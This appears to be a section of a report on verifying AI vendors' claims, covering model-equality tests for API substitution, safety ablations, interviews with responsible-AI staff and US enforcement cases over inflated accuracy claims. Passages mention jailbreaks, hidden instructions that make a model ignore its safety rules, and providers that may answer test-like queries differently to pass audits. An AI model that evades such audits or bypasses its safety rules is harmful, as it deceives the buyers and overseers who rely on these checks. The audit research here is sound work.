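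Outsiders can check Cisco's description of its security chatbot, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco built on Llama 3.1-8B. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) state in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* that the model has had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. They gave it 400 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and it refused or answered safely 92% of the time. With LlamaGuard, a separate filter, the figure was 99%. They also warn that they did not train the model to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Anyone can download the model and the prompts and run the test again.

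### Testing which model gives the answers

Application companies often rent open-weight models from a cloud host. The host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. If the host does this secretly, the application company may unknowingly advertise a model that its customers are not getting.

Asking an assistant which model it runs on is not a conclusive test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt to tell three models that they were Llama, which usually changed how the models identified themselves. Models' answers about their own size and numerical precision were also unreliable.

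Statistical tests compare the answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the procedure, which needs a reference copy of the advertised model:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to the reference copy, with the same settings, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and answers of up to 50 tokens.
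2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester computes a similarity *k*. A simple choice is the share of positions at which the two answers have the same token.
3. The tester combines the similarities into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *p* and *p*′ are answers from the reference copy and *q* and *q*′ are answers from the API, then

   MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)],

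   where E means the average over pairs and prompts.
4. The tester pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random, computes the distance again, and repeats this many times. The random splits show how large a distance chance alone produces.

Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 24% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the API, but an answer from the reference copy matches an answer from the API at only 22%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.04. If only three of 1,000 random splits produce a distance that large, the API is probably not serving the reference model in the same form.

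In simulations, this test detected quantization and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. When a model had been fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even if the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (points of access to a particular model) from nine providers in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, and 11 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

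A failed test does not show that the provider swapped the model, because quantization, a watermark or a faulty setting would also change the answers. At the time, only two of the providers had disclosed such changes. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection in the paper and published their code and a million model answers, so others can check the method.

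### Accuracy and false accusations

Later audits found that the test could miss small changes and react to trivial ones. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from a quantized version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Classifiers trained to recognize a model's style did no better than guessing at distinguishing quantized models from the originals, although earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart.

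*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt from a reference copy of the advertised model, scores these and the API's answer by how predictable their words are to the reference copy, and finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. A standard statistical test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

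Zhu and colleagues measured the test's accuracy by varying the share of altered answers from none to all and averaging the chance of detection. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden instructions that made the model ignore its safety rules, 39% to 64% for quantization to 4 bits per weight, and 5% to 13% for quantization to 8 bits. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, harmful or benign, within the first pass through them.

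On live services, the MMD test mostly agreed with the older test about which endpoints differed from the reference. One exception was a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, which the MMD test flagged every time. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model 21% of the time.

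Honest providers differ in settings such as how much randomness they allow, how strongly they discourage repetition and what default instructions they add, and they often don't document these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the two older tests to tolerate a realistic range of these differences. With 200 requests, neither test then detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model.

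The company's method first estimates the single randomness setting that best fits the whole batch of answers, because an honest provider's settings affect all of them. It then counts the answers that would still be very unlikely to come from the advertised model. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the method had at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute. Under ordinary user settings, it had practically no chance of detecting one substitute, an earlier release of the same model on the developer's own platform. With fixed settings and short answers, its chance of detecting that substitute was 42%. The company compared its product with adapted versions of rival methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

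False alarms matter because the result may be a public accusation. On 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, for a Gemma model under ordinary user settings, where the test also caught every simulated substitution of the main substitute. Suppose 5% of such endpoints really substitute a tenth of their answers. If every honest endpoint had that false-alarm rate, a flag would be correct with probability

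0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.069) ≈ 43%.

A flagged provider therefore deserves a second test and a chance to explain its settings before anyone accuses it.

Two other papers try to reduce false accusations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of answers that come from another model. Its estimate was 53% when all the answers came from another model and 4% when only the randomness had changed. *AgentProv* (2026) examines which software tools an agent chooses, because tests of an agent's wording can wrongly flag an honest provider. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

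Some sellers misrepresent which model they provide. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One of them advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. A dishonest provider can treat queries that look like tests differently, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it.

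Cai and colleagues consider two stronger checks. One uses log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each word was. These reveal small changes to the weights, but many providers supply few or none. The other uses a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, which can certify what weights and software it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output by less than 3%. The provider has to install it, and the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

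### Finished products and undisclosed base models

All these tests work best on a bare model. A finished assistant has a system prompt, retrieved documents and filters, which change its answers even when the vendor is using the model it names. Zhu and colleagues' test is good at detecting hidden instructions, but a clinic assistant from an honest vendor has them too. Buyers also have little control over the test. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and cannot control sampling or access logs.

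Application companies are in a better position to test their own suppliers because they can query the model without the rest of the product. At these prices, they could test every month and keep the results as support for the claims they inherit from those suppliers. They have no reference weights for a closed model such as GPT or Claude, but they can compare its answers from month to month to check whether it has changed.

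These checks assume that the vendor has named a model. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes programming tools, released a coding model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor had access under an "authorized commercial partnership". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

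Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model went into its base model, Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training. These accounts contain no evidence that Cursor lacked a license or made a false safety claim. But until the base model became known, customers couldn't look up how its developer had trained or tested it, or ask whether Cursor's additional training had preserved its safety behavior.

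Zhu and colleagues distinguish equality testing from fingerprinting, which looks for traces of a model's origin that survive fine-tuning. A buyer can use an equality test to check whether a supplier has altered a named model, but needs fingerprinting to investigate a suspected undisclosed base model. An equality test would not have identified Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2, because Composer 2 was supposed to differ from it.

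### Why outputs seldom prove a process claim

Knowing which model a product uses doesn't show how the company trained or tested it. On HarmBench, Cisco's model did better than Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which had received safety training. Someone who saw only the two results would probably guess that Cisco's model was the one with safety training.

Cisco trained its model partly on machine-generated examples, revised its training data after several rounds of testing with people, and wrote a system prompt that improved safety in internal tests. Any of these could have helped, and Cisco's report doesn't isolate the reason. More generally, a model can learn to refuse a request from human ratings, from a written list of principles or by imitating another model's refusals. If these methods produce similar answers, a buyer can learn almost nothing from the answers about which method the company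 used.

Red-teaming is even harder to detect from outside, because it changes a product only if the testers find faults and somebody repairs them.

Internal records can settle these questions if they connect the safety work to the product on sale. For Constitutional AI, the principles, rewritten answers and training logs should be traceable to a particular set of weights. The company can then compare the hash of those weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the hash of the weights its product uses. For red-teaming, a convincing record would include an attack that succeeded on a dated version, the change engineers made in response, and the same attack failing on the next version. A log of only passes would be less convincing, because the tests may have been easy.

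### Removing one layer

A company may use a safety method without knowing whether it helps. It can find out with an ablation, which means running the same prompts with and without one layer of protection and keeping everything else fixed.

By Cisco's figures, the model alone failed on about 32 of the 400 prompts, and with LlamaGuard it failed on about four. The filter stopped roughly seven in eight of the harmful requests that the model would have mishandled. All the prompts were malicious, so the comparison does not show how many legitimate questions from security staff the filter would block.

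Han and Takahashi measured how a small weight adjustment intended to restore refusals affected both safety and the answering of harmless requests. On the Llama models, the average safety score rose by 8.5 points and the score for answering harmless requests fell by 2.1. On Qwen3.5-27B derivatives, the safety score rose by 5.6 and the score for harmless requests fell by 7.6. A vendor that reported only the safety gains would make the patch look better than it was.

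When a company tests a layer that can both fix and break answers, such as safety fine-tuning, it should count the prompts whose results changed in each direction. Suppose that out of 400 harmful prompts, the training turns 40 unsafe answers into safe ones and 25 safe answers into unsafe ones. The net improvement is (40 − 25)/400, or 3.75 percentage points. If the training had no effect on average, each of the 65 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The company would need more prompts to be confident that the training helped. It should also run each version several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

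Testing safeguards by removing one at a time can make each seem less useful than it is. If the model and the filter both catch the same harmful request, switching off either one changes nothing, but switching off both lets the request through. A company with three safeguards can test all eight combinations, or at least each safeguard alone and all three together. Customers usually can't run these tests because they can't switch off a vendor's safeguards.

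### A large-scale comparison of words and conduct

Privacy researchers can more directly observe what an app does, because it has to transmit the data it collects. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the data sent by Android apps in Spain's Google Play Store with the disclosures in their privacy policies.

The researchers ran 2,611 apps on test phones. They left each app idle for two minutes, then had software tap and swipe at random for three. Throughout, they intercepted and decrypted the app's network traffic and searched it for personal data, such as advertising identifiers, locations and details of the phone. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to list the types of data collection disclosed in each app's privacy policy. They counted an omission if an app sent a type of data not listed in its policy.

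Of the 2,187 apps with a usable policy, 491 (22.5%) sent data that the policy did not disclose. The rate was 49.5% for apps from public institutions (231 of 467) and 15.1% for popular commercial apps (260 of 1,720). Most of the undisclosed data was technical, such as the phone's model and software version. Only 0.5% of apps sent location data without disclosing it, so the 49.5% rate does not show that half of Spain's public apps secretly track people.

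GPT-4o sometimes misread policies, and a disclosure it overlooked could be wrongly counted as an omission. In tests on translated policies in 24 languages, it scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed and false detections. Five minutes of random tapping would also miss data that an app sends only after a user logs in or makes a purchase. These errors make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a threefold difference between public and commercial apps.

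Public institutions have less to gain from selling data, so lying for profit alone doesn't explain the difference. Much of the undisclosed data traveled through ready-made components and cloud services from other companies. An institution may not know what data a component sends, much as an application company may not know that its host has changed the model. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers checked the app store's short privacy labels instead, with omissions in 7.1% of public apps and 7.9% of commercial ones. They caution that the labels cover fewer types of data, which leaves fewer omissions to find.

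Similar checks could catch some false statements about AI products. If an app on a customer's phone sends messages directly to a model supplier that the vendor never named, its network traffic will show this. More often, the app sends everything to the vendor's own servers, which pass it on to the supplier. It is mainly the company's employees who can see whether a filter then checks the message and whether anyone tested that filter before release.

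## What employees say happens inside

Researchers have been asking employees of AI companies about this kind of work since at least 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is broader than safety and includes fairness, privacy and the explanation of a model's decisions, so only part of this research concerns the methods vendors advertise. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

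Four studies bear most directly on the gap between policy and practice. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) draws on interviews with startup entrepreneurs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draw on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products, mostly at very large firms. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) examines product managers, who set a product's priorities and schedule. The first three studies are now dated, since their latest interviews took place in July 2023, when some participants described colleagues racing to add generative AI to their products.

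| Study | Participants | Employers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winecoff and Watkins | 23 entrepreneurs, interviewed | 20 early-stage US startups | Marketing differed from internal practice |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly ethics staff, interviewed | Firms with about 6,000 employees or more | Ethics staff had to rely on persuasion because launches came first |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 ethics staff, interviewed February–July 2023 | Eight technology companies, five with at least 80,000 employees | Staff could measure problems but seldom decide on repairs |
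| Smith and colleagues | 25 US product managers, interviewed; 303 people, surveyed | Mostly technology firms in the interviews, many industries in the survey | Managers were unsure what responsible use required and who was in charge of it |

### Who can stop a launch at a large company

At the large firms, ethics workers usually had no authority over the product. Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time and money, while senior leaders set the launch dates. An ethics worker who wanted a new dataset or a fairness test sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for it from its own budget. Most teams were friendly, but they often asked for advice only after the model was trained, when any large change would delay the launch.

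Ethics staff had much more control over finding problems than over fixing them, according to Ahlawat and colleagues. At a company with well-defined AI guidelines and release procedures, one applied scientist joined a major project three months before its launch and recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." An ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team kept the disputed feature, which it considered a selling point, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Participants also said that companies had known before release about some of the faults that later made the news.

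A company in this position could truthfully say that specialists tested its product before release. A buyer might assume that the company also fixed the problems they found, but the specialists had no power to ensure that.

One participant said some product teams gave testers no access that matched what customers used, so testers could audit the product effectively only by writing scripts to collect its output. Some teams also kept release dates secret, which made it hard to plan repairs.

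Ethics staff had more say at companies with established review programs. Product teams there had to submit risk assessments and test results at several checkpoints. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave slower ones for later versions. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question cherry-picked data. Lawyers had even more power. One participant said a single lawyer could override any amount of executive disagreement by calling something a legal requirement.

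Such programs have probably become more common. Deng and colleagues find more specialist jobs, mandatory checklists and internal audits in studies published since 2023. Part of the apparent increase may come from how researchers recruit participants, because people with "responsible AI" in their job titles work at companies that have created such jobs. More than 120 of the 161 papers still report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development, though many of those papers may describe the same few large employers.

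### What safety work competes with

Employees at large companies said they were rewarded for things other than safety. Jae (a pseudonym), a product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues, said that promotions depended on shipping products. Ali and colleagues heard that companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users. Ethics staff struggled to produce a comparable figure because harms that did not happen are hard to count. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by making it less engaging, and the intern never saw strong enough evidence to show this. The same team had three bosses in three months, and each reorganization could undo working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

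A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that fairness work had virtually no chance when there was no near-term legal risk and the work would clearly hurt the product's results. If the same is true of safety work, companies will do it most reliably where it reduces legal risk or helps revenue. This would help explain why the vendors in the AI Agent Index publish many data-security attestations but few results on how their agents behave.

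Teams also have different ideas about who is responsible for addressing risks. Earlier research called product managers "gatekeepers" because engineers and designers thought the managers made the decisions. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and some at larger companies assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the risks. The specialists in the other two studies, however, said they could not make product teams act. A company can therefore have several teams that care about a risk, each believing that another has the final say.

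*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions, and links it to competition. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, which one researcher coded without interviewing anyone. Frimpong chose these firms partly because they had documented governance controversies, so finding tension at all four is unsurprising. The study found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as evidence that mature programs are at risk. It includes no firms under less competitive pressure, so it can't show that competition weakened oversight at any of the four. Testing its idea would require internal records or interviews.

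### What startups reported

The startups in Winecoff and Watkins' study had raised less than $50 million or had not gone past their second major round of venture funding. Many adapted models that universities or large technology companies had already trained, much as today's application companies do.

These entrepreneurs said their internal practice was more careful than their marketing suggested. Many called "AI" a buzzword but used the term because investors and clients expected it. Several said they selected data carefully and checked their models' validity, and one had academic collaborators test the models independently. Two presented this scientific work to investors, who dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

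The same pressure distorted outcome claims. One entrepreneur said that published accuracy had to be at least 90%, and that the company would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if necessary. Top-3 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the model's three best guesses, and top-5 allows five. Suppose the right answer is among the first three guesses in 84% of cases and is the fourth or fifth in another 7%. The switch would raise the advertised accuracy from 84% to 91% without changing the model. Another startup trained on more varied data so that its model would work in more situations, but this made its advertised accuracy look worse than that of competitors that used uniform data.

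Nobody checked these accounts, and the entrepreneurs had reason to present themselves as serious scientists. Winecoff and Watkins say their sample is not meant to represent startups in general.

The findings about large firms don't transfer easily to a twelve-person company, where the founder who writes the trust page may also approve each release. Such a company may have no ethics team to overrule, and the likelier obstacles are lack of time, money and knowledge. Some recent studies of people who build applications on language models are very small. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), for example, reports interviews with five practitioners, working on products such as banking chatbots and call-center summaries, about how their teams find and fix failures. Five interviews are too few to show how common any practice is, though they can suggest what to ask in a survey.

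### Responsibility for a model someone else trained

A company that rents a model may be unable to find out what its developer did to make it safe. One manager told Smith and colleagues that even with "open" models, it was impossible to see which biases had entered during training or which values the developer had applied when adding safeguards. In the survey, 38.3% of respondents said they asked about a model or its data to understand its limitations.

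These interviews are better evidence that companies lack information than that they deliberately pass responsibility to the developer. The managers quoted on this point wanted to know more about the model, and did not argue that the developer's tests made their own unnecessary. But the result for a buyer may be similar, because when a vendor advertises that it builds on an aligned model, the employee in charge of the product may have no more evidence for the claim than the buyer.

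### How individual employees narrow the gap

Employees can do some safety work without anyone's approval. Smith and colleagues distinguish easy individual steps, such as keeping private data out of an outside model, from work that needs staff, tools and agreement between teams. The survey's figures broadly fit this distinction. Of the 303 respondents, 46.9% said they took steps to protect privacy, 30.0% tested for bias, 25.4% audited generative AI tools and 14.2% did adversarial testing or red-teaming. About a fifth reported doing nothing.

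Ethics staff at large companies also learned to present their work as a way to improve the product. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues describe staff who built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used to compare product versions, so the results appeared beside the business figures. This made testing routine but did not oblige anyone to act on the results.

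Ethics workers spent more time with receptive teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so their efforts reached some products and missed others. This pattern fits Crilly and colleagues' idea of muddling through, and it means that a company-wide claim about testing could be true of only some products. The work can also be risky for them. One participant left an employer after realizing that anyone who found a serious fault near launch would have to act as a whistleblower, without protection.

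### Unwilling, or unable?

In Smith and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said that they or their teams were unclear about what responsible use looks like. Fewer named a lack of resources or tools (46.2%), training (39.3%) or incentives (37.0%). Taken at face value, these answers suggest that not knowing what to do is a bigger obstacle than bad incentives, although respondents may be more willing to admit that they are confused than that they don't care.

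Other evidence also points to a lack of know-how. More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the expertise to do it well. In one study, many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify the model. Their tests therefore could not show them whether the model was fair. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which draws on tests of several chatbots, argues that research has concentrated on models in isolation and that developers urgently need a systematic way to test finished applications.

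A startup may not be able to afford a tester, but a firm with 100,000 employees that has no one to test a major product has chosen to spend the money elsewhere. Some staff at the large firms had also found the faults and proposed remedies before the product shipped, so lack of knowledge can't explain the failure to fix them. Decoupling is therefore the better explanation for much of what employees at large companies describe. Lack of time and skill is more plausible at small ones, but the evidence is too thin to be sure.

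Survey respondents whose organizations had a generative AI policy were also more likely to report each practice the survey covered, which counts against the most cynical version of decoupling, in which policies are always empty. For red-teaming, the odds ratio was 14.44. Smith and colleagues say this means a policy made red-teaming about fourteen times more likely, but that overstates the difference because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy reported red-teaming, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply that about 43% of those with one did, which is less than nine times the rate. The association also may not be causal, because each person reported both the policy and the practice, and someone who knows about the policy is more likely to have heard of the practice.

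### How far to trust the answers

The 14.2% figure does not measure how many AI vendors red-team their products, because fewer than half of the survey's respondents were product managers and many worked in fields such as manufacturing and retail. The question also asked what they did "when using gen AI tools", which includes having a chatbot write an email. A weakness of the interviews is that Google funded the research and a large California technology company sent the invitation to its employees and partners, although the researchers promised participants that the company would not see their answers.

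Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited nondisclosure agreements. Frustrated employees could be overrepresented among those who agreed. If half of the people contacted were frustrated with their employers, and 22% of them agreed to talk compared with 11% of the rest, the overall participation rate would be about one in six, as in the study, but two-thirds of the participants would be frustrated. The interviews could also understate problems if the companies with the most to hide have the strictest agreements.

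Employees also know only part of what their company does. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had, which may show how isolated such teams are. An employee who says "nobody here tests for that" may therefore not know about the colleagues who do. Managers can also overlook problems. One director said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, though academics had repeatedly criticized racial bias in its algorithms.

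### Matching accounts to dated claims

The four studies mostly compare practice with general principles or marketing, so they can't show how often a specific statement such as "we red-team our assistant" is false. A stronger study would randomly sample application companies, including small ones, and collect archived copies of their trust pages. Interviewers who didn't know what each company had claimed would then talk to at least two people there in different jobs. They would ask about specific events, such as when someone last tried to break the product, which version they tested and what changed afterward. They would also ask to see a test log or repair record.

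The results would give a likelihood ratio for the public claim. If 64 of 80 companies that red-team publicly claim to do so, and 60 of 120 that don't red-team make the same claim, the ratio is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. Interviewing the companies again a year later would show whether those that overstated their practices had since adopted them. Repeat interviews are feasible, since Deng and colleagues describe a study whose researchers questioned the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023.

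Some employees will not admit to a false claim even anonymously. Survey researchers can protect them with a coin toss. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether the company has advertised a test that nobody ran, so no single "yes" is an admission. If a share *y* of answers is "yes", the estimated share of people who know of such a claim is 2*y* − 1, so 60% "yes" answers would imply 20%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, compared with four for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

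## What enforcement cases reveal

A company can't refuse a government investigator as easily as an employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can turn down a researcher's interview. US consumer protection agencies can demand internal test records and question staff. Since 2024 they have brought several cases over claims about AI products. The settled cases described here concern accuracy, bias and testing, not the words "aligned" or "red-teamed", but the same legal test would apply to those words.

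### The legal test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

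A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. The FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024) warns that a company calling its tool accurate and bias-free needs proof "at the time you make the claim", and that later testing isn't enough. Texas, like many other states, has a similar law forbidding "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade, according to the law firm Orrick's case summary, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024).

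The invented sentence's claim "red-teamed by experts" could fail this test in three ways. It is false if nobody attacked the product. It is misleading if experts attacked only the underlying model but a reasonable buyer would think they had attacked the finished assistant. It is unsubstantiated if the founder wrote it without evidence of the red-teaming. The claim is plainly material if a hospital group buys only from vendors that red-team. "Industry-leading" is safer for the vendor, because courts usually treat vague praise as puffery, a boast that no reasonable buyer relies on.

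Under the substantiation rule, an agency can avoid much of the testing that an outsider would have to do. To show that a claimed rate of one error in 100,000 is unsubstantiated, investigators can ask what evidence the company had on the day it published the figure. They don't need to find the errors that would prove it false. A company that guessed may have broken the law even if later tests prove the guess right.

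### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. Both limits equal one in 100,000, so a hospital would need to know what Pieces meant by "critical" and "severe" to tell the two claims apart.

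Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces on September 18, 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time, according to a press release (Texas Attorney General, 2024). Paxton's office found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The press release gives no estimate of the true rate.

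Even a small error in the advertised rate could involve many patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces has produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of one in 100,000, about 54 of 5.4 million summaries would contain a severe hallucination, compared with 5,400 at one in 1,000.

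Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate, which it told HIPAA Journal was the "sole focus" of the agreement. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which the company said did not mention the safety of its products or offer evidence of a risk to the public. The objection has some merit, because the press release presents a disputed statistic as evidence of a danger to the public without naming a patient harmed by an error.

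A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks clinical summaries at random and a second AI checks them against the medical record, flagging any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews and corrects the flagged summaries. If physicians see only flagged summaries, the company's count leaves out every error the second AI misses. If the second AI caught half of the errors, the true rate would be twice the reported one. The company would also need the roughly 300,000 error-free checks calculated earlier.

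Pieces says it gave investigators an interview and extensive documents on its risk categories, metrics, supporting evidence and calculations. Paxton's office therefore had material that no outside tester could obtain. The public has only the office's conclusion and the company's denial, because the office did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it investigated.

The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that needs a district court's approval under *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58* (Public.Law). Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing.

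In its settlement with the Texas Attorney General, Pieces accepted duties of disclosure. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* gives the fullest account of them. If Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It may not misrepresent its accuracy, testing methods or monitoring. It must also give customers documents that describe the data or models used in training and the product's purpose, known limits and possible misuses. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that customers must receive what they reasonably need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

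A hospital could use these documents to check whether Pieces' definition of "severe" included a wrong dose, and whether the company had counted errors before or after a physician corrected them. But Pieces must explain a metric only if it advertises one, so it could also comply by no longer advertising the metric.

The assurance lasts five years, although Pieces said Paxton's office could rescind it after one. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and used its technology in a new product called SmarterNotes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*.

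### A borrowed model with a borrowed score

The FTC's case against Workado shows how an inherited claim can go wrong. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models, and said the tool was "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more".

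According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company "did not build, train, or fine tune" the model. It used a free model from Hugging Face that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had published their test results. Workado based its 98.3% accuracy claim on the results for academic text. It did not test the model on marketing copy, which made up most of what its customers submitted.

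The students had also tested non-academic text. Their best accuracy on it was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text and compared the product to a coin toss. That overstates the failure. If both of the students' figures come from a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 95.8% of the human ones, because (53.2 + 95.8)/2 = 74.5, while a coin toss would get only half of them right. The advertised 98.3% was still far above the students' best accuracy on such text.

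Anyone who knew which model Workado was using could have found the mismatch from public information. The students had described their training data and published the weaker results alongside the strong one. Their score may have been sound for abstracts, but it was unsupported once Workado applied it to different text and different AI models.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, dated August 21, 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it already holds competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep its test protocols, the test data, a record of how it kept training data out of the tests, and its reasons for thinking the test data match how customers will use the product. It must also keep evidence that contradicts a claim, including complaints. An application company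 that kept the same records for its red-teaming could answer most of a careful buyer's questions.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The second group wanted Workado to publish its tools' accuracy on its website too. The FTC refused both requests because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. Workado therefore has to show its evidence to the FTC on request, but not to customers.

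### Testing that companies had not done

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The service was partly a downstream product, since its components included an API connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to an extract from the FTC's complaint on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024). The FTC alleged that none of the service's technologies had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of law, that employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so.

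A lawyer with a DoNotPay subscription could have found a badly drafted contract, but could not have known whether anyone at the company had checked such contracts before release. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations.

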